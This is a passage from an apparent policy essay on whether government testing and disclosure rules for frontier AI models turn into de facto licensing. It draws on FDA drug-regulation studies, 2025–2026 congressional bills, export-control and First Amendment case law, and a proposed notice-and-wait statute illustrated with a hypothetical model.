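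Companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the amendments, and Peltzman's equation predicted roughly the same afterward, but the actual average from 1963 to 1970 was about 16. Peltzman also looked for the benefit Congress wanted, less money wasted on ineffective drugs. If such drugs had been common before 1962, doctors should have abandoned many of them with experience, but sales data showed little sign of this. He concluded that the amendments had cost consumers about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their prescription drugs.

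The drop is real, but the amendments may not explain all of it. Chemists may have been running out of easy discoveries, which would have reduced new drugs under any law. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tested this in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain. Between the early and late 1960s, new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain, so something other than American law caused a large part of the decline. Grabowski and colleagues still estimated that the stricter rules had roughly doubled the cost of developing a new drug. Britain had begun voluntary reviews in 1963, so the comparison may understate the effect of regulation.

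Peltzman's estimate of the benefits looks weaker. The amendments led the FDA to have expert panels review the drugs it had let onto the market since 1938. By 1984, the FDA had found 1,051 of 3,443 products (about 31%) ineffective. Some of these may have sold poorly, but finding so many suggests that doctors were worse at spotting useless drugs than Peltzman's method assumed.

Thomas found in 1990 that the amendments hurt small American companies much more than large ones. The small companies lost much of their research productivity. The large ones lost less, and they gained sales because they had fewer new competitors. This is the best evidence for the critics' argument about incumbents, since a rule that reduces innovation overall can still benefit the biggest companies.

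A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for meeting review deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000. That same year, Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA staff disputed their data. Together, the two studies suggest that hiring reviewers is a better way to reduce delay than pressing existing staff to decide by a fixed date.

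None of this tests premise 3 directly. Before 1962 the FDA could already refuse a new drug, so Peltzman compared a strict approval system with a lenient one. New drugs last went without any review in 1937, before the sulfanilamide deaths led to the 1938 Act. The main lesson of the drug studies for AI is that how much proof an agency requires and how many people it employs can matter as much as whether it has a veto.

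Approval might be worse than no visibility for most hosted models. It is unlikely to be worse for the weights of a model that could help cause a mass-casualty attack, if officials have a test that can detect that ability. Premise 3 is therefore too broad. The critics' conclusion also requires *L* to be several times *V*, and the drug evidence is far too indirect to support such a large ratio for AI.

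### Power to block without a duty to approve

Some companies and policy writers want the government to be able to stop a dangerous release without having to approve every safe one. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a version of this in a June 2026 essay. According to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*, he wants mandatory third-party testing and a government power to "block or deter deployment" if a model poses unacceptable risks.

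Anthropic (2026) published a detailed framework at the same time. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test for four kinds of danger: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish the results and regularly hire an independent evaluator to review their risk reports.

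Under the framework's main option, an agency could act if a required report or evaluation was missing, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic pairs these powers with checks such as going to court.

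The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) likens Anthropic's framework to the Federal Aviation Administration and contrasts it with a plan OpenAI had published eight days earlier, under which the evaluator cannot block a release. The comparison with aviation makes Anthropic's proposal sound stricter than it is. An aircraft maker needs a certificate before it can sell a new design to airlines. Anthropic's framework gives the agency access to information and the power to stop a model, but developers don't have to wait for its consent. If the agency does nothing, the model stays on sale.

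The middle position avoids the indefinite wait that makes licensing burdensome, but it works poorly for open-weight models, because once the weights are published it is too late for an agency to act. eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* reports that Anthropic wants mandatory testing before release for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. For open-weight models, testing would help only if officials could also act on the results before the developer published the weights, so the middle position needs at least a notice-and-wait rule for them.

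Rivals have a reason to distrust the proposal, since Anthropic can afford to comply with it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its dominance. The revenue and spending thresholds weaken that charge because they exempt small companies. But they would also exempt a small company that trained a dangerous model. Anthropic partly acknowledges this gap by suggesting a threshold based on capabilities as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

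Many people who dislike ad hoc government control could accept this position. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* called the June directive "rushed, opaque, and legally dubious". It suggested that the directive might eventually help Anthropic because the industry now wanted a more predictable legal process.

### The bills in Congress

Bills in Congress already combine government visibility into models with the power to block their release. The oldest is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in the Department of Energy's tests and meet its demands for information. A developer that didn't comply could not release its model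 and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The bill does not require a model to pass the department's tests. The department must give the developer a report on the risks it found, but a bad report does not make release unlawful. The bill therefore combines information access and testing access with a heavy penalty. Its weak point is that it does not define "participate". A developer that has submitted its model and answered every request could reasonably say that it has participated, even if the department never runs the tests. If the department could insist on finishing the tests before release, its inaction would block the release, and the bill would work as a license.

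It also requires the energy secretary to send Congress a plan within 360 days that recommends, among other things, "licensing requirements" based on the test data. The department must also develop options, potentially including nationalization, in case artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blogger's commentary, predicted that the program was "certain to morph into an active regulatory effort". Critics hardly need a slippery-slope argument, because the sponsors wrote the move toward licensing into the text. However, the program itself would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

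Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, has offered two bills. One, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), from July, would give the National Security Agency a model and its weights for testing at least 21 days before release. Operators of critical infrastructure could use a secure test facility to see how new models affected their systems. The agency would offer security guidance, which the bill calls voluntary, but could not refuse the release.

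Under the penalty clause, a developer that skips the 21-day step must pay at least $100,000 for each day its model is available without the agency's "voluntary" guidance. A developer that gave access on time owes nothing, so the clause does not create a license. But for a developer that broke the rule, the fine appears to keep growing until the agency issues its guidance, so a delay by the agency could increase the amount owed.

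Warner's other bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would create an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access to new models. This is again testing access, though with more than twice the delay. On September 29, 2026, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

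Cruz was meanwhile negotiating a different bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), negotiators were considering a duty of care. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft would let the federal government block models and would override state AI laws.

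As described, the draft would give the government both access to information and the power to block a release. Whether it led to licensing would depend on who had the burden of proof. If the secretary had to show that a model was unsafe, a developer could release it without waiting. But if the secretary could block any model whose developer had not yet proved reasonable care, cautious companies would seek an official's agreement first, and this would probably lead to de facto licensing.

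| Bill | What officials would get | Kind of rule | Status at the start of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Tests, plus code, data and weights on request | Information and testing access, with a ban on releases by developers that don't take part | Sponsors pressing for a vote |
| Warner, July | Model and weights 21 days before release | Testing access | Introduced |
| Warner, AI Safety Board | 45 days' access | Testing access | Blocked on September 29 |
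| Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Proof of reasonable care on request | Information access and a stop power | Talks at a standstill |

The Cruz and Klobuchar talks lost momentum quickly. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill the following week. By September 29, they still had no agreement, and Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

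### Who would accept approval, and who fears it

Not all supporters of stronger rules want licensing. On September 16, a coalition of 20 organizations wrote to Senate leaders that the government should set binding safety standards and require independent audits (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies. They argued that companies had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models, and that transparency would fall short without binding standards.

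The letter does not mention licensing. Congress could enforce such standards with penalties, as it does for car makers that certify their own vehicles, or it could require a favorable audit before release. Groups that agree on standards might well disagree about which to choose. ControlAI would accept licensing because it thinks the possible harm is too great to risk. The public may accept it too. Anderljung and colleagues cite a January 2022 poll in which 52% supported FDA-like approval for certain AI systems, and a later one in which 70% did.

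Opponents have different fears. Open developers could lose the freedom to publish weights, and startups and researchers could lose the models they build on. Free-market groups fear arbitrary officials, while Republican leaders talk mostly about innovation and China. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson warning Congress to "not smother American innovation". That same week, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. By then his administration had forced one company's models offline and held back another's, so a president can oppose a licensing law and still use much of the power it would give him.

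## Legal safeguards that keep disclosure from becoming permission

Premise 4 of the slippery-slope objection is that no drafting can keep a visibility duty from turning into licensing. That is true of later legislatures, because one Congress can't bind the next. In 1964, for example, Congress repealed companies' right to register pesticides under protest. But much of the escalation in other cases happened without a new law. The FDA stretched its 60-day review period, the EPA got companies to suspend their review periods, and OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 because officials asked. Drafting has a better chance of restraining agencies and presidents, because they have to work within statutes they can't amend.

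### A clause that denies authority to license

The simplest safeguard is a sentence stating that a law does not authorize licensing. It keeps an agency from arguing that a power to test models implies a power to approve them. Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409 is such a sentence, but it could not prevent the June directive against Anthropic. As printed in the Federal Register, section 3(c) begins "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize", so it limits only the interpretation of section 3 and does not prohibit licensing under another law.

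The Commerce Department relied on a different law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so it needed no authority from section 3 of the order, and section 5(a)(i) preserves agencies' existing powers. A disclaimer covering the whole order would not have affected the export law, because a president can't repeal a statute by executive order. Trump could have told Commerce not to use its export powers on AI models, and the department would have had to obey until he changed his mind. But Anthropic could not have enforced that instruction in court, because under section 5(c) the order gives nobody a right to sue the government.

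Section 3(c) also disclaims only a "mandatory" requirement, so it does not cover a developer that waits because an official asked it to. Cooperation did not protect Anthropic either. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the company had given the government a preview and worked with it to reduce risks before the controls were imposed.

Disclaimers can be weak even in statutes. The 1965 Medicare law begins by barring federal officials from supervising or controlling the practice of medicine. Officials still attached many conditions to the payments that hospitals depend on, and in 2022 the Supreme Court let them require hospital staff to be vaccinated against COVID-19.

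### Export controls, emergency powers and procurement

A stronger disclaimer would have to deal with the other laws that officials could use to control a release.

The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, which Bloomberg published on June 16, relied on export law. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, although the letter itself barred all foreign nationals. It also cited a provision on interim controls for emerging technology. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a letter binds a company immediately, without the public comment period that new rules normally require.

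It is doubtful that Commerce had this authority. Inside the United States, export rules apply when someone "releases" technology or source code to a foreigner, and a person who types a question into Fable never sees its code or weights. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that this rule does not even cover object code, the form of a program a computer runs, though experts can sometimes work out the source code from it. Commerce could reply that foreign labs can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on June 23, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

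Congress may settle the question in Commerce's favor. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which Rozenshtein says would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. A testing statute would therefore have to state that Commerce may not use export law to restrict access to a hosted model, except through the statute's own procedure for stopping a model. The Berman Amendment is a precedent for such a limit. It bars the president from using emergency economic powers to control "informational materials", but the 2018 export law has no equivalent. The new limit should still let Commerce stop a company from sending weights to a hostile army, which is much closer to the traditional purpose of export controls.

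Emergency production powers need a similar limit. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to fill government orders first, and it lets the president allocate scarce goods and services. A president might argue that a frontier model is a scarce service and reserve it for defense. The testing statute could let the government have its orders for a model filled first but forbid it to use the act to delay or narrow the release to everyone else.

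Procurement is harder to limit because any buyer may choose its suppliers. Congress could let agencies require tests of the models they buy, but bar them from blacklisting a company for a lawful release or from making a contract conditional on withholding a model from other customers.

Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon shows why the limit should cover more than one statute. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked the government from designating the company a supply-chain risk. The law firm Jones Walker reports that she gave three independent grounds, including unlawful retaliation for speech and a lack of notice before the punishment. But the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a different statute, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the company was still challenging that designation in another court. In April, that court had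 refused to suspend it, Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

### Clocks, judges and closed lists

If the law sets a fixed deadline for officials to respond, a developer can lawfully release a model once the deadline passes, even without an answer, so officials can't block a model by ignoring it. Merger law has used this kind of deadline for 50 years. Restarts weakened a similar deadline in drug law. A legislature can prevent them by starting the count with an automatic receipt and letting it run while officials ask questions.

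Order 14409 has a different fault. Its 30-day period comes before a developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", not before public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order does not define those partners, limit how long they alone may have the model, or set terms for anyone else to get it. A few chosen companies could therefore keep exclusive access indefinitely without anyone missing the 30-day deadline. It would be better if the developer had the right to release the model to anyone once the period ended.

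Voluntary delay, which weakened the deadline for reviewing new chemicals, is harder to prevent. Congress can forbid officials to ask for more time, or make them publish every request, but it can hardly force a company to release a model. A developer that wants to please the government can still announce a later release date.

If only a judge can block a release, officials must show their evidence to someone outside their agency. This guards against an agency gradually widening its own powers. Merger law again has the best-known version of this rule. The rule does little for a company that gives up before the hearing, as some merging companies do, and judges may defer to secret evidence about national security. The delay before a ruling could also be disastrous during an attack, so officials need some power to act first and go to court immediately afterward.

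If a law lists the only grounds for holding up a model, a judge knows what officials have to prove. The list might contain serious help with mass-casualty weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, and loss of control over a model. Officials could not then hold up a model because they disliked its maker or its answers to political questions. Securities law limits the SEC in a similar way.

A closed list of grounds for refusal can fail to limit officials if its wording is vague. Maryland once let a board of censors refuse any film that tended, "in the judgment of the Board", to corrupt morals or incite crime, which gave the board almost unlimited discretion. The phrase "national security" could have the same effect in an AI law. But a precise list omits dangers that nobody foresaw.

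### Separate testers, limits on use and publication

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* proposes that CAISI test models and that the Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export-control office, restrict a model only after CAISI issues a written finding. This requirement would keep officials who fear blame from acting on their own suspicions. Under it, CAISI would have had to confirm the Fable jailbreak before the government took the model offline.

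Both offices belong to the Commerce Department, which weakens the separation between them. A secretary who wanted to stop a model could press CAISI for a finding that supported the decision. The separation is better in aviation, where pilots and mechanics report safety problems to NASA, which does not regulate them. The Federal Aviation Administration may not use the reports to punish anyone unless the reports concern an accident or a crime.

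The aviation system also limits how reports can be used. People report more when their reports can't become evidence against them, and the agency can't use voluntary reports as a means of control. Order 14409 mentions restrictions on "use" and disclosure but leaves their terms to the framework, which the White House did not publish. The Atlantic Council article raises the concern that companies will stop sharing information if doing so can trigger enforcement, so it proposes review thresholds that don't depend on what companies volunteer.

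That worry is in tension with the article's own plan, in which CAISI's findings, based partly on access that companies grant, lead to restrictions. Making the tests compulsory would remove much of the difficulty, because a company could no longer protect itself by refusing. But a complete ban on using test results would be dangerous. If CAISI found that Heron could help attack a water system, it would need to be able to tell someone with the power to intervene. The limit therefore needs an exception for the listed hazards, which officials may be tempted to interpret too broadly. Even under a strict limit, an agency that learns of a weakness from a confidential test may know exactly where to look for other evidence of it.

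Published criteria let a developer predict what will happen to its model, and published decisions let a judge or a competitor check whether officials treated similar models alike. The Atlantic Council article calls for criteria that distinguish a bug a company can patch from a national emergency, and that state how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. It notes that many export restrictions come with a public explanation. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that the classified process in Order 14409 gives the public no chance to comment on the criteria.

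Public criteria can be too vague to be useful, for example if they refer only to "all relevant risks". If they are detailed, however, a developer could train its model to pass the known tests without making it safer. The government could publish the level of danger that matters and keep the test questions secret.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date can apply to one order or to the whole law. The Atlantic Council article recommends that emergency orders lapse after 30 days unless the government produces new evidence. It argues that this rule would have kept the Fable directive from becoming an open-ended bargaining chip. But Commerce lifted that directive after 18 days, so a 30-day limit would not have ended it sooner. The requirement for new evidence would have mattered more, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

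An expiry date on the whole law means legislators must vote again to keep it, which helps prevent powers from surviving only because nobody reconsiders them. Legislators may still renew the powers, as Congress did with several surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act, most of which it made permanent in 2006. A useful law can also lapse by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share data about threats, expired for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025 because Congress did not renew it in time.

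### Informal pressure and prior restraint

The US Constitution provides some protection even if a statute doesn't. The First Amendment limits how far officials can use threats to suppress speech, and it places especially strict limits on prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before it occurs.

In 1956 Rhode Island created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth. The commission could not ban books, but it sent distributors lists of "objectionable" titles, including the novel *Peyton Place*. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and usually reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. One wholesaler received at least 35 such notices. Each time, the wholesaler stopped filling orders for the listed books and collected unsold copies from shops, and a police officer usually visited to ask what it had done.

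In *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the commission's notices were unconstitutional censorship. The wholesaler would have broken no law by ignoring them, but the justices did not regard its compliance as voluntary. "People do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats," Justice William Brennan wrote. The Court's reasoning is close to the idea of de facto licensing, since it judged the notices by their effect rather than by the commission's formal powers.

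Two years later the Court considered a formal license. A Baltimore theater owner named Freedman had shown a film without submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state admitted that it would have licensed the film but convicted him anyway. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the justices reversed the conviction. A state could require people to submit films in advance, they held, but only if

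- the censor had to prove that the film was not protected speech;
- the censor had to issue a license or go to court within a short, fixed period, and any ban before the court ruled was as brief as possible; and
- the court had to decide promptly.

Maryland's law met none of these conditions. The board had no deadline, and in the only reported case that showed how long an appeal took, the first court ruling came after four months. The appeals court had overturned the board in every reported case, which suggests that the censors often went too far. The Court contrasted Maryland's procedure with a New York procedure against obscene books, under which a judge had to rule within two days of the hearing. *Freedman* allows something like a notice-and-wait rule but not a license that an official can withhold by doing nothing.

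The most recent of the three cases, *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), concerned alleged pressure on gun groups through an insurer. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers. The National Rifle Association alleged that she had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* quotes the principle that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly".

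Officials may still argue, criticize and persuade. *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) lists four factors courts use to tell persuasion from coercion: the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the listener, whether the listener took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. The Supreme Court called these factors helpful but did not make them a fixed test.

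After the NRA's victory, the case returned to a lower court, and the Second Circuit's *Nat'l Rifle Ass'n of Am. v. Vullo* (2025) gave Vullo immunity from damages. Insurance Business' *NRA loses First Amendment appeal as court shields NY regulator* explains that no earlier case had clearly established that pressure over a service such as insurance, rather than publishing, was unlawful. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in February 2026, as SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* records. An official who pressured an AI developer could probably make the same defense against damages, but a court could still order the pressure to end.

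### How far these cases protect AI models

*Bantam*, *Freedman* and *Vullo* all protect speech, but it is unclear how much of an AI model counts as speech. The Supreme Court has not decided whether software or a language model's output is protected. Some federal appeals courts have held that source code can be expressive because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, but they have also allowed the government to regulate what the code does.

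In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect courts to extend First Amendment protection to the algorithms engineers write to train a model, but doubt that it will cover the weights, which are machine instructions that no person reads. They think it also covers text people use a model to produce, much as it covers a corporation's spending on political speech. If they are right, a ban on publishing an algorithm would face a serious challenge, but a delay in releasing weights might not.

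Even if releasing a model is speech, *Freedman* may not apply. Mark and Scher cite a 2002 decision about park permits, in which the Court held that rules that don't regulate the content of speech do not need *Freedman*'s safeguards. The government would only have to show that such a rule substantially served an important interest. A test of whether a model can break into a power grid might count as this kind of rule, but a test of whether it gives instructions for a biological weapon looks more like a rule about content, for which the government needs a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn law. Mark and Scher think a careful licensing law could meet even that standard. However, they favor restrictions on dangerous models, and a developer's lawyer would reply that checking what a language model can say is censorship.

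Informal requests are also hard to classify. When officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, Commerce had considerable power over AI companies and had just used it against Anthropic, which resembles *Bantam*. But nobody has reported an explicit threat, OpenAI never said it felt coerced, and the officials were worried about hacking rather than any opinion the model might express. OpenAI might well have lost such a case, and it showed no interest in bringing one. Customers who wanted the model would have had trouble suing in OpenAI's place. The Supreme Court turned away the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri*, a 2024 case about pressure on social media companies, because they had not shown they were entitled to sue, according to the Congressional Research Service.

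A developer has its strongest legal claim when officials punish it for what its own people say. Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic rested partly on such retaliation and did not depend on whether model weights are speech. A legislature that wants *Freedman*'s protections to apply to model releases should write them into the statute instead of relying on the courts to supply them.

### A notice-and-testing statute in outline

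The outline below combines the strongest version of each safeguard. Before releasing a frontier model to anyone outside the company, the developer would notify the government and give government testers access. It would then wait 30 days for a hosted model or 60 days for published weights, which no later order can recall. These numbers are only illustrative. This is a notice-and-wait rule with a stop power, which is stricter than plain testing access.

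| Safeguard | What the statute would say | What it costs in safety |
|---|---|---|
| No authority to license | No agency may require permission for a release or block one under any law, including export, emergency and procurement law, except as this statute provides | Officials lose other quick ways to take a hosted model offline |
| Clock | Release to anyone becomes lawful when the period ends, and questions do not pause it | Models that nobody had time to test go on sale |
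| Court order | Only a federal judge may block a model for more than seven days, and the government has the burden of proof | A judge may reject a correct warning |
| Closed list | The grounds are serious help with mass-casualty weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, and loss of control | An unforeseen danger falls outside the list |
| Separate tester | CAISI becomes independent of Commerce, which may act only on CAISI's written finding | A mistake by CAISI can prevent any action, and the handover takes time |
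| Limits on use | Agencies may use test results to repair vulnerabilities, seek an order on a listed ground, or prosecute lies to the testers | Evidence of other violations goes unused |
| Publication | CAISI publishes its criteria in advance, and agencies publish every order and every request for delay within ten days | Attackers learn what worries officials, and developers can train for the tests |
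| Expiry | An order ends after 90 days unless a judge renews it on new evidence, and the statute ends after five years | Protection may lapse while the danger remains |

The list of grounds needs a baseline, since older models and search engines already give attackers some help. CAISI could compare each new model with a fixed set of models that it updated every few years after public comment. Comparing it with the newest models on sale could let the danger grow in small steps, as it could with medical devices, because no model would ever qualify if each were only slightly more dangerous than the last.

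### An agency that stalls

Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical hosted model, files its notice on day 0. Heron can go on sale on day 30 even if CAISI never replies. If CAISI sends a long list of questions on day 29, the date doesn't change. The developer would have to answer them and could be fined if it didn't, but it could sell Heron in the meantime.

An official might then phone the developer and ask it to delay the release by a few more weeks. The statute would require the agency to publish that request within ten days, so competitors, reporters and members of Congress would learn of it. The developer could still agree to wait, perhaps because it hoped for a large federal contract. The official could also break the law by keeping the call secret, and a company that wanted to stay on good terms with the agency would be unlikely to report it. The safeguards make de facto licensing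 more visible and easier to resist, but they can't stop a developer from choosing to comply.

When the review deadline passes, a developer can release its model whether the agency was obstructive or overworked. If CAISI can examine two models a month and receives notice of five, three go on sale untested. CAISI could reduce the danger by starting with the most capable models, but it would need more money and staff to test them all.

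### A real and urgent hazard

Suppose CAISI discovers on day 20 that Heron can help a beginner attack a water system. It sends Commerce a written finding on day 21, and Commerce goes to court on day 22. The judge can study classified evidence in private with security-cleared lawyers for both sides. The statute gives the judge five days to decide, so the ruling comes by day 27, three days before Heron could go on sale.

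If Commerce wins, Heron stays off the market while the developer repairs it. CAISI then has seven days to test the repaired version. If it doesn't respond by then, the order ends, because otherwise the agency could turn the order into a license by never finishing the test. The deadline could also let a bad repair reach the market.

A discovery on day 29 would leave too little time for a hearing. Commerce could block Heron for up to seven days on its own authority if it filed its case within 24 hours. It could do the same on day 40, after Heron had been on sale for ten days, and the developer would have to switch the model off at once. If the developer had instead planned to publish the weights, they would still be private on day 40 under the 60-day rule. By day 70 the weights would already be published, and an order would come too late to keep them private.

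The judge is the largest source of risk in this design. Suppose CAISI's tests catch half of all dangerous models and judges wrongly reject one in five of the government's sound cases. The statute would then block 40% of dangerous models, while a licensing agency with the same tests could block 50% by refusing to approve them. If the judge wrongly rejected the case against Heron, the model could go on sale on day 30. Officials could still warn the public about Heron and help the water company repair its systems, and the developer might hold the model back.
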